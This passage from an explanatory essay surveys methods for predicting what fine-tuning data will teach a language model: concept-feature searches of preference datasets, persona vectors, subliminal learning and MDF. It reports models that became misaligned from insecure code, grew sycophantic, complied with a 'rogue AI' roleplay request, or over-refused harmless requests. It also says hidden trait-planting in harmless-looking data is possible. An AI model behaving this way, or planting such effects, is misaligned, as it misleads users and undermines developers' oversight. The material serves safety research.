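A forecast can be right about a score and still miss a change in behaviour that matters to users. DataDecide's ten main benchmarks compare the probabilities a model gives to a list of answers. The model never writes a reply, so these benchmarks can't show whether it flatters users or adds unrequested code. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, comes closer to measuring behaviour. Luo and colleagues also predicted scores on it, with a typical error of 2.17 points. But it is one set of multiple-choice questions, and a model could do well on them and still lie about a refund in a business simulation.

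The developer also has to choose the test before making the forecast. Someone planning to fine-tune GPT-4o on the insecure-code dataset might have predicted its effect on programming scores, but would have had little reason to test whether the model would advocate enslaving humanity. Luo and colleagues warn against using TuneAhead as a safety filter because it does not assess the purpose or social effects of a fine-tuning task.

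Developers could in principle test each small proxy model directly for flattery or dishonesty. Khaddaj and colleagues mention toxicity as something developers might want to predict this way, but their language-model experiments measured only loss and accuracy on ordinary test sets. Harmful data may also affect small models less than large ones. The insecure-code dataset had less effect on weaker models than on GPT-4o, so a developer who had tried it only on a weaker model would have underestimated the harm. This is one reason for developers to forecast traits from the activations of the model they intend to train, rather than from a smaller model.

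## Searching a dataset for spurious features before training

A benchmark forecast describes the effect of a dataset as a whole. To find out which habits a model might learn from the data, a developer has to look at the individual examples, and the simplest systematic way to do that is to count words.

### Testing one word at a time

Suppose people have sorted a set of texts into two equally common categories, A and B, and one word appears in 400 of the texts. If the word had no connection with the label, about 200 of those texts would be in A. The actual number is 260. A z-score expresses the gap in standard deviations:

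$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}=\frac{0.65-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/400}}=6$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share in A, $p_0$ is the expected share and *n* is the number of texts that contain the word. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in a billion tries. The calculation assumes the texts are independent, so the evidence is weaker if one person wrote 100 of them.

Testing a whole vocabulary requires a stricter cut-off. With 20,000 words and a cut-off of about 2, roughly 1,000 words would look suspicious even if the labels were random. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate of 5% by the number of tests, which raises the cut-off to about 4.7. The word in the example still exceeds this. But a word can have a high z-score and still be only weakly correlated with the label. A word that appears in 40,000 texts reaches a z-score of 6 when only 51.5% of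 them are in A, though it barely helps predict the label.

In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues used the term "annotation artifacts" for patterns that crowd workers leave behind when they write examples. In the datasets they studied, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On one dataset, a classifier that saw only the second sentence was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one-third for guessing. This was partly because workers often used words such as "nobody" and "never" when writing contradictions.

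In 2021, Matt Gardner and colleagues went further and described language understanding as a "competency problem", in which no single word should help predict the label because its meaning depends on the rest of the text. On that assumption, every word with a high enough z-score is an artefact. The assumption is a strong one, since "excellent" predicts a favourable film review because of what it means. Eisenstein's argument that almost every feature correlates with the label to some degree also counts against it.

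### From words to concepts

Counting each word separately can miss a style that many different words express. Suppose ten formal words each appear in ten texts, no text contains more than one of them, and seven of each word's ten texts are in A. Each word has a z-score of only 1.3, but the 100 texts together have a z-score of 4. Someone who already suspected formality could count the words as a group, but it is hard to know which groups to try.

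Word counts can also miss problems that depend on context. "I can't help with that" is a good reply to a request for bomb-making instructions and a bad one to a request for a soup recipe. If a dataset rewarded refusals of recipe requests and penalised refusals of bomb requests, the two could cancel out in the totals.

A language model can read a dataset's examples and describe patterns in them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* turns a dataset of preferences into a short list of written principles, chosen so that a language model following them can reconstruct the annotators' choices. The list is easy to read and can help reveal bias in human feedback, but it can only include patterns that the model detects and describes.

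Concept features offer a way to search without choosing the patterns first. They usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns to rewrite a long list of activations *h* as a sum of a few components:

$$h\approx b+\sum_f z_f\,d_f$$

Each $d_f$ is a fixed direction, $z_f$ is the strength of feature *f* in the text, and *b* is a constant. The SAE may have thousands of features, but nearly all of them have zero strength on any given word. One feature might be active on refusals and another on discussions of scripture. Nobody specifies these concepts in advance. A language model usually names each feature afterwards by reading passages where it is active, so the name is a hypothesis.

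*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses such features to compare sets of texts. One difference it found between Grok-4's responses and those of other models is that Grok-4's anticipate the user's needs and offer to refine the answer, a habit that can't be identified by any single word.

### What human feedback rewards

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used concept features to examine seven preference datasets. It left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because its method represents the content and style of a response much better than its correctness.

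They convert each response in a pair to a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. An SAE breaks the difference into 32 features, of which about four are active for an average pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the two responses differ. To check the description, a smaller model applies it to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match its activity. They then estimate how each remaining feature relates to the choice:

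$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, $z_j$ is the strength of feature *j* in the difference, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ shows whether responses with the feature tend to win against others of the same length. Without the length term, any feature common in long responses could look preferred.

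On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In many of these pairs, users chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. Annotators of HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, showed the opposite preference, and engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's predicted win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets may be training the model on contradictory preferences.

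The features explain much, but not all, of the annotators' behaviour. They predicted choices with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model, which is a language model trained to score responses, averaged 0.77. Annotators had also explained some of their choices in writing. About 60% of those explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

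To test whether the refusal feature affects training, Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where it was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores did not measurably change. This is good evidence that the original pairs had taught the reward model to give refusals lower scores. The other features have not been tested this way.

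### Searching pairs by topic

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also take the topic into account in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They aim to predict, before preference training starts, what it will change. The work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, whose announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, also promotes a product based on it.

Their main dataset is Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 assembled for its Olmo 3 models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT examples and trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model's activations. They then train this same model with DPO, so the features describe how it represents text before that training. Movva and colleagues instead took their embeddings from an unrelated model.

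For each pair, the researchers record the share of tokens on which each feature is active in the chosen response and in the rejected one. SAEs often split one concept into many narrow features, such as bold text in different file formats, so the researchers group features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters.

They also sort the pairs into 512 topics, with an average of about 480 pairs each. For this step they add the activity in the chosen and rejected responses together, so the topics don't depend on which response won. If they had used the difference instead, they would have grouped together pairs in which refusals lost, and the finding that refusals lose in that group would only reflect how the group was formed.

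Next, they measure which response shows a concept more. For pair *i* and a cluster $R_m$ containing $|R_m|$ features, the score is

$$u_{i,m}=\frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\Big(\mathbf 1\{c_{i,g}>\tau\}-\mathbf 1\{r_{i,g}>\tau\}\Big)$$

where $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the shares of tokens on which feature *g* is active in the chosen and rejected responses. The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition is true and 0 if not, and the threshold τ is 1%. If three of a cluster's four features pass the threshold in the chosen response and one does in the rejected response, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

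The main statistic is the average score inside topic $B_k$ minus the average outside it:

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\operatorname{mean}(u_{i,m}\text{ over pairs in }B_k)-\operatorname{mean}(u_{i,m}\text{ over all other pairs})$$

Suppose a cluster of refusal features averages −0.30 on stories about crime and +0.05 everywhere else. The difference is −0.35, so the data penalise refusals on that topic much more than on others. Subtracting helps correct for chosen responses being longer, which may give every feature more chances to appear. But it also hides anything the data reward equally on all topics. If chosen responses used more bold text everywhere, the difference for bold text would be near zero on every topic, and a developer would have to check the overall average to see the pattern.

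There are more than 400,000 combinations of topic and feature cluster, so many will look unusual by chance. To reduce these false positives, Bhalla and colleagues calculate the difference separately for even-numbered and odd-numbered rows and keep a combination only if both halves have the same sign. This check is weak because a combination with no real effect would pass half the time. By default, they also rank the remaining combinations by the smaller of their two effects, which removes more of the noise. Neither step helps much with repeated templates, which can appear in both halves.

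A companion search first groups the features that appear in prompts. It then selects the examples that express a group most strongly and compares their chosen and rejected responses with those of the remaining examples. This can separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals to give ordinary advice.

### What the search found in Dolci

The dataset-wide search found pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. Many use a fictional setting to excuse the request. In one, the prompt casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer for an unnamed substance. The chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the model gave more harmful answers on standard safety tests than before.

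The prompt-specific search found stranger patterns. Chosen responses to questions about sensitive topics, such as stigma, contained many links. Chosen responses to physics questions praised the user, for example by calling their confusion a sign of deep thinking. One group of prompts asked for fan fiction in which a character bathing in a pond passes gas and kills the fish. The chosen responses contained the story, while the rejected ones were refusals. The researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each pattern to check whether the model had learned it.

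| Behaviour tested | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Links that did not work, total | 37 | 412 |
| Praise for nonsense physics, scale of 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Benchmarks named from a description | 8% | 25% |
| Features of the fan-fiction genre, average score | 3.26 | 3.87 |

The physics result shows why an ordinary evaluation might miss such a change. The model scored about the same on a broad set of sycophancy tests before and after DPO. But after DPO it was more sycophantic when users presented meaningless equations, which few evaluators would think to try.

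The benchmark result is harder to interpret. In Bhalla and colleagues' example pairs, the prompt asks which dataset suits a research idea. Both responses name the same dataset, but only the chosen response explains the choice. These pairs may reward explanation more than knowledge of benchmarks, even if the trained model did become better at naming them.

### What an R² of 0.9 measures

Goodfire reports that its predictions match what the model learns with an R² of 0.9. To measure this, Bhalla and colleagues gave the model prompts from Dolci before and after DPO and ran the SAE on both sets of responses. They then compared the change in each feature cluster with the change they had predicted from the preference data. The R² of 0.9 is for the dataset-wide search, and the prompt-specific search had an R² of 0.58.

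The result is useful evidence because training could have changed the model unevenly, and on these prompts it mostly changed the model in proportion to the patterns in the data. But the test was fairly easy. DPO makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones, so the model should come to resemble the chosen responses on prompts from the same dataset, and a high R² partly confirms that DPO worked as intended.

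Goodfire's paper does not compare its forecasts with those of a language model or a word count, so these simpler methods might have done as well. Goodfire argues that a language model reading the data has to guess what training will teach, whereas concept features measure it directly. But the features measure what is in the data, and what a model will learn from it still has to be inferred.

The prediction and the outcome also rely on the same features. If a cluster named "refusal" actually responded to apologies, a model that apologised more would match a predicted increase in "refusal" despite the wrong name. The R² is therefore weak evidence that a developer who reads the names will expect the right behaviour.

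A few large changes can also dominate R². If ten of 100 clusters change by 10 units and the other ninety by 1 unit, with increases and decreases balancing out, a forecast that predicts the ten exactly and no change for the rest has an R² of 0.92. In Dolci, the dataset-wide search tends to find common features of responses, such as formatting and stock refusal phrases, which a developer would probably notice anyway. The surprising habits came mostly from the prompt-specific search, which had an R² of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower R² to rarity, because a typical prompt cluster covers about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

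The safety tests and the four tests in the table are more convincing in that they use new prompts and don't rely on the SAE to score the answers. In all of them, the behaviour changed in the predicted direction. But the researchers chose these behaviours from the top of a long list and don't report how many other predictions they tested or how many failed, so a developer can't tell how often a highly ranked prediction comes true. Both R² figures come from one model and one dataset. Goodfire's announcement refers to predicting the effects of reinforcement learning, but the experiments used DPO.

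### The goblin test

One way to test a search is to plant a feature in the data and see whether the search finds it. Bhalla and colleagues planted mentions of goblins, a habit that had appeared in real models. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses to mention goblins and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the chosen response mentioned them. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. They did the same with other traits, including excessive cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence.

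The experiment in the paper supports the claim that the method can fix a known problem, but not that it can find one, though Goodfire's announcement describes it as proof of both. The researchers already knew the trait and generated examples with and without it to calculate a direction in the model's activations. They then used that direction, or a written description of the trait, to suppress the trait during training. A test of discovery would need one team to plant a trait and another to search for it without knowing what it was. It would also need a count of false alarms.

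As a test of removal, the experiment went well. All four methods they tried reduced the goblins substantially.

### Removing what the search finds

The most direct method is to filter the data, either by deleting whole examples or by skipping the words that express the unwanted trait. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples but adds an instruction asking for the trait, so that the model can associate the behaviour with the instruction. The developer leaves the instruction out after training. Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the trait during training, so the weights need to change less in that direction.

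Reward shaping changes the training objective instead. In the version that Bhalla and colleagues used for refusals, the loss on a preference pair is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta+\lambda(s^+-s^-)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is how much more the model now favours the chosen response than it did at the start, and β is a constant. The scores $s^+$ and $s^-$ measure how strongly the chosen and rejected responses resemble refusals. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

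Suppose λ is −2 and the rejected response is the one that refuses, so that $s^+-s^-$ is −1. The added term is then +2. At the start of training, when $\Delta_\theta$ is zero, this cuts the pressure to prefer the chosen response to about a quarter of its usual strength. If the chosen response refuses instead, the added term is −2 and the pressure rises by about three-quarters. The model therefore learns less from pairs that reward unsafe compliance and more from pairs that reward refusal, including refusal of harmless requests.

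The table shows results for two of the four models tested. The 70-billion-parameter model used the Tülu 3 preference data instead of Dolci.

| Model and training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before DPO | 15.7% | 88.8% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7% | 98.8% | 43.4% |
| DPO without the worst 5% of pairs | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% |
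| DPO with reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| Tülu 3 70B before DPO | 7.4% | 88.4% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 19.7% | 97.6% | 62.3% |
| DPO without the worst 5% of pairs | 5.0% | 94.0% | 62.2% |
| DPO with reward shaping | 0.3% | 85.6% | 63.1% |

Reward shaping produced the safest models, but they refused about one in seven harmless requests. Filtering was a better compromise. After DPO with 5% of the pairs deleted, all four models tested gave fewer harmful responses, answered more harmless requests and were more accurate than before DPO, although Llama's safety gain was tiny. These results are for the best setting of each method, so a developer's first attempt would probably do somewhat worse.

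The narrower habits were much harder to remove. A search for links in the chosen response flagged 9,732 pairs, and deleting all of them reduced the number of dead links only from 412 to 354. The best attempt on physics praise lowered the score from 2.18 to 1.80, still well above the original 1.32. Removing the fan-fiction cluster left the score slightly higher, at 3.91, and removing the benchmark cluster had a similar result. Only the reduction in dead links was statistically reliable.

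These failures also weaken the claim that the search identifies the data responsible. If the fan-fiction pairs had been the main cause, the habit should have faded when they were removed. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. They suggest that other DPO pairs, which reward related behaviour, strengthened what the model had already learned from those stories. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the stories from both stages.

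Correlated features are hard to separate even when they are easy to measure. In another experiment, the researchers tried to suppress bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes one at a time. Most methods also reduced the other formatting habits. SAE features were more selective but less effective overall, probably because each one covered only part of a habit.

### Correlations that a model never learns

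A pattern in the data may have no effect because the model already behaves that way. Llama was quite sycophantic before DPO, which may be one reason its general sycophancy hardly changed. Concept features taken from the chosen and rejected responses do not show how the model would have answered on its own, so a forecast also needs to account for how often the model shows the behavior before training.

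The model may also rely on a different feature that predicts the same labels. In the toy dataset of 1,000 prompts, formality predicts code with a z-score of about 19, but it adds no information once we know whether the user asked for a program. A significance test would flag formality whether or not the model had learned to use it. As with the pictures of stars and moons, only an experiment can show which feature a model relies on.

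Rare patterns may have too little influence to change the model, and a short training run may end before the model learns them. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, models trained on secure code and models trained on insecure code looked alike for about the first 40 steps.

The search can also miss things that a model learns. Nothing in the insecure-code examples mentions enslaving humanity, so an auditor who searched the data for that idea would not have found it. The number sequences that passed on misalignment had even less visible content. A list of suspicious features is therefore incomplete as well as too long. Programs such as SURF and TURF start instead with a trained model's behaviour.

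### When to call a correlation spurious

Statistics can show that a feature correlates with the preferred response, but not whether it should. Movva and colleagues found that in Community Alignment, a preference dataset about people's values, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. The annotators seem to have been penalising answers that strayed from the point, since the researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the centre or on the left politically.

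The LMArena refusals differ because users did prefer the unsafe answers. The correlation accurately reflects what those users wanted, but it is a problem because the developer wants something else. Whether the pond stories are a problem is more debatable. Goodfire calls them "very unwelcome", but another developer might think a model should write a silly, harmless story when asked, and that the refusals were the mistake. For that developer, the model would be learning the intended rule from the same 0.3% of the dataset.

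Developers can make such judgements more reliable by writing cases that the dataset lacks. For the sustainability feature, they could write a prompt asking how a factory should cut its emissions, with one answer that discusses the environment and one that ignores it. If a reward model trained on the dataset scores the second answer higher, it has learned a rule that the annotators probably didn't intend.

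## Predicting trait changes from the model's activations

Searching a dataset reveals patterns in the text, but not what a particular model will learn from them. To predict that, a developer can run the training examples through the model before training it and check whether its activations resemble those that accompany a trait, such as sycophancy. This can reveal effects that people would miss by reading the examples, for example if the model represents insecure code and malice in similar ways. However, the developer usually has to choose the traits in advance, and the methods are better at predicting whether a trait will increase or decrease than by how much.

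### Extracting a trait vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. The developer supplies the trait's name and a short description. A program then writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and the model responds to both. The trait vector is the difference between the average activations:

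$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

Here $\bar h^{+}$ is the model's average activation at one layer over responses that show the trait, and $\bar h^{-}$ is the same average over responses that do not.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) generated 100 responses for each trait, using 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction. A judge model scored every response for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that failed either test. Responses that ignored the instruction would otherwise blur the difference between the two averages.

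Researchers use steering to test whether a trait vector influences behaviour or is only correlated with it. Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. When Anthropic's researchers did this, the "evil" vector made models discuss unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts.

### The projection difference

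Suppose a model had only two activations. If its sycophantic responses average (5, 2) and its candid ones average (2, −2), the trait vector is the difference, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction, (0.6, 0.8). A response's projection measures how far its activations lie along that direction. For activations of (4, 3), the projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8.

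To make a forecast, the developer compares each training response with the response the model would have given to the same prompt before training.

| Prompt | Training response | Its projection | Model's own response | Its projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 4.8 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (5, 0) | 3.0 | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The average of the last column, 1.8, is the dataset's projection difference. In general, for *n* prompts $x_i$ with training responses $y_i$ and the model's own responses $y'_i$, it is

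$$\Delta P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y'_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where *h* is the average activation over a response.

The subtraction accounts for what the model already does. The training responses in the table have an average projection of 3.9, but that alone doesn't show that training would change the model. If the prompts were thank-you notes and the model already answered them just as warmly, its own responses would also average 3.9 and the difference would be zero. This correction requires the model to write its own response to every prompt, or at least to a sample of them.

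*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests why the projection difference might predict the effect of training. Fine-tuning can have much the same effect as adding one fixed vector *b* to the activations on every input. If *b* points along the trait vector *v* (*b* = α*v*), fine-tuning is equivalent to steering with *v*, and the projection difference estimates how strongly the data move the model in that direction. Fine-tuning can also change a model in other ways, so the equivalence is only approximate.

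### Tests on whole datasets and single examples

Anthropic's researchers tested the method on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and did further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They built datasets that produce the three main traits, including some with no obvious connection to those traits. For example, training on wrong answers to school mathematics problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination.

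Datasets with a larger projection difference generally produced models that showed more of the trait. The shift in activations that fine-tuning caused also correlated strongly with the change in behaviour. But the researchers designed these datasets to produce the traits, so the datasets probably differed more than two ordinary candidate datasets would, which makes them easier to rank.

A further experiment supports the idea that the shift in activations helps cause the change in behaviour. The researchers used activation steering to supply the trait during training, then removed the steering afterwards. The models mostly kept their good behaviour, with little or no loss of accuracy on MMLU.

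The method can also score single examples. The researchers took three sets of examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models, and fine-tuned models on each. One set had high projection differences, one had low ones, and one was a random sample. Models trained on the high-scoring set showed the trait most strongly, and those trained on the low-scoring set usually showed it less than those trained on the random sample.

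The pattern held even after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. These results are stronger evidence than the tests on purpose-built datasets, because the conversations are real and the effects were hard to predict from the text. But the researchers compared the two ends of a very large collection, which doesn't show how well the method separates examples near the middle.

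### Trait vectors during pretraining

This kind of forecast assumes that the vector still represents the same trait after training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found good evidence for this by extracting vectors from 17 copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Because these were base models, the researchers prompted them with a description of a character called Alex and a question such as what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

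Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These vectors could still steer the final Instruct model after the rest of pretraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The vectors may have existed earlier, because the method for finding them works only once a model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

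The early vectors were crude versions of the later ones. The earliest and final vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and random directions in a space this large would score close to 0. In one test on a base model, steering raised the average evil score by 11 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26 points, so it probably changed some responses a lot and others hardly at all.

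The results were broadly similar for Apertus-8B, another open model, except that evil vectors extracted before it had been pretrained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the final assistant. A developer should therefore extract vectors from the exact model that is about to be trained. Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, so those vectors will probably remain valid throughout it.

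### When trait vectors mislead

Extracting a trait vector works only if the model will show the trait when asked. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard procedure gave no usable vector, though a vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model could be used instead. It also found that some pairs of traits interfered with each other when their vectors were combined. A dataset that shifts several traits at once may therefore not have the effect that separate projections predict.

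A vector can also identify a trait perfectly and still give an unclear forecast. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a paper on how training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned, compares two kinds of training text, "instructed-false" and "immersive-false", for each of seven facts. It projects both kinds onto eight trait vectors in Qwen3.6-27B. These vectors had perfectly separated held-out responses with each trait from those without it.

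The instructed-false text scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, but higher on dishonesty for only four and on manipulativeness for only three. The immersive-false text scored higher on evil for three facts and on callousness for three. A developer who checked only the evil vector could have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who checked only the sycophancy vector. If training produced a trait outside the eight, none of the vectors would detect it.

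### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that makes reading the data almost useless for predicting how a model will change. The researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, saying that it loves cats. They then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers, discard any output that contains anything besides numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never receives the system prompt, but it becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

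Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves. The system prompt identified the model as Qwen, identified it as ChatGPT, or was empty. The table shows how often the copies named the wolf after fine-tuning, compared with 8.9% before.

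| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no system prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student trained under the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf almost every time under that prompt, but almost never when the prompt called the student Qwen. An evaluator who tested it only as Qwen would have concluded that training had made it less likely to name the wolf. Saying that the student acquired a general preference for wolves is therefore misleading.

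The effect also depends on the training settings and can easily disappear when they change. These students were trained with LoRA, whose rank sets how many independent directions each block of weights can move in. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared in full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. But later experiments produced it at every rank by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. They also produced it in full fine-tuning by using up to a million examples, so the effect is not limited to LoRA.

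### How weak signals add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general explanation. They start from the probability that a model gives to a response *r*, given a system prompt *s* and a user's prompt *p*. Their hypothesis is that its logarithm is roughly the product of two vectors:

$$\log \Pr[r\mid s,p]\approx\langle \phi(s),\,\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

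The vector φ(*s*) represents the system prompt, and ψ(*p*,*r*) represents the prompt and response. Each has around 10,000 numbers, far fewer than the number of possible texts. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors' matching numbers and adding the results.

The next step is to measure how much a system prompt changes the probability of one training response:

$$\Delta=\log\Pr[r\mid s,p]-\log\Pr[r\mid p]\approx\langle \phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing),\,\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

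The symbol ∅ stands for an empty system prompt. If a model is 1% more likely to write a certain list of numbers when told that it loves owls, Δ is about 0.01. Nobody could see that difference by reading the list. But over 10,000 examples, Δs of 0.01 add up to 100. If their signs were random, the total would typically be only about 1, positive or negative.

Data from an owl-loving teacher do lean the same way on average, because the teacher wrote the responses under the owl prompt and they tend to be ones that the prompt makes more likely. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, assume that fine-tuning mainly moves φ(∅), the model's default behaviour, and leaves ψ almost unchanged. Under this assumption, the student's default moves towards φ(*s*), so the student behaves somewhat as if someone had told it to love owls.

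If this explanation is right, ordinary data should also contain such signals. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on an existing preference dataset. They scored each pair by subtracting Δ for the rejected response from Δ for the chosen one, removed pairs that directly concerned the target behaviour, and kept those with the highest scores. Models trained on one selection answered in Spanish, although it contained only English. Other selections made models prefer a particular animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. The selections also worked on models from different families than the scoring model.

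These experiments show that harmless-looking data can have large hidden effects, and that someone could plant such effects deliberately. The researchers searched for pairs whose small effects all go in the same direction, so the results don't show how often this happens by accident. In an unselected dataset, many of the small effects would cancel out.

A developer could use the same score to make a forecast by summing Δ over a whole dataset for a suspected system prompt. This would reveal a lean towards owls only if the developer had thought to test a system prompt about owls.

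### Data2Behavior and MDF

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use the name Data2Behavior for the task of predicting unintended behaviour before training. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), doesn't need a trait vector. The untrained model reads the training examples, and the researchers average its activations at the last token of each one. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

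$$h_f=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i,\qquad \tilde a=a+\alpha h_f$$

Here $a$ is the model's normal activation, $\tilde a$ is the altered one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. The researchers make this addition at every layer. The forecast is the share of answers generated with the altered activations that show the behaviour, such as naming the panda as a favourite animal.

Four of the datasets came from models told to love pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. The panda data were number sequences, and the others contained short answers to ordinary requests, such as "AAB" for a rhyme scheme. Keyword searches found nothing suspicious, and neither did GPT-4o, even when its instructions explained subliminal learning and listed signs to look for.

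The researchers also tested for unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts. They used the secure and insecure code from the emergent misalignment experiment and two sets of harmless instructions, one of which discussed safety. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Training data and behaviour | Before training | After training | MDF forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda data: names the panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
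| UK data: names the UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Reagan data: names Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York data: names New York | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Instructions with safety topics: unsafe answers | 40.75% | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Instructions without safety topics: unsafe answers | 40.75% | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code: unsafe answers | 40.75% | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code: unsafe answers | 40.75% | 45.40% | 44.85% |

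MDF predicted the direction of the change correctly in seven of the eight cases, but it was often wrong about the size. Its prediction was far too low for Reagan, whom nearly every answer named. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it predicted that 23.2% of answers would name the panda, but 63.4% did. On the four safety rows, its average error was 4.0 percentage points, barely better than the 4.2 points from assuming no change.

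The New York forecast failed apparently because fine-tuning itself disrupted the model's preference for New York, a problem that affects other methods too. Training on neutral data lowered the share of answers naming New York even further, to 0.8%, so the New York data apparently only made the drop smaller. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences often shift during neutral fine-tuning, and that initially common preferences fluctuate most. The correlation between starting probability and later fluctuation was 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another. To isolate the effect of a dataset's content, researchers therefore need to compare the trained model with one trained on neutral data, as well as with the original.

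The choice of α is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took the strongest effect that still left the model coherent. This favours forecasts of an increase, so the method was unlikely to predict the fall for New York. The forecast is also sensitive to small changes in α. For the instructions without safety topics, it was 46.9% at α = 1, 52.1% at α = 2 and 1.1% at α = 3, where the model's writing became incoherent. The 5.2-point gap between the first two forecasts is larger than the actual change of 4.1 points.

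For the instructions with safety topics, subtracting the average activations had almost the same effect as adding them. The rate of unsafe answers was 48.0% at α = −2 and 47.25% at α = 2. Some of the predicted increase may therefore come from disturbing the model's activations rather than from anything specific to the data.

MDF is faster than fine-tuning, however. The panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took 2,519. For Gemma-3-12b-it, the forecast took 708 seconds and fine-tuning took 7,371. Four examples from the Reagan dataset were enough to predict an increase. But every example in that dataset came from the Reagan-loving model, and a real dataset that mixed biased and ordinary examples would probably need a larger sample.

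### Knowing which behaviour to test

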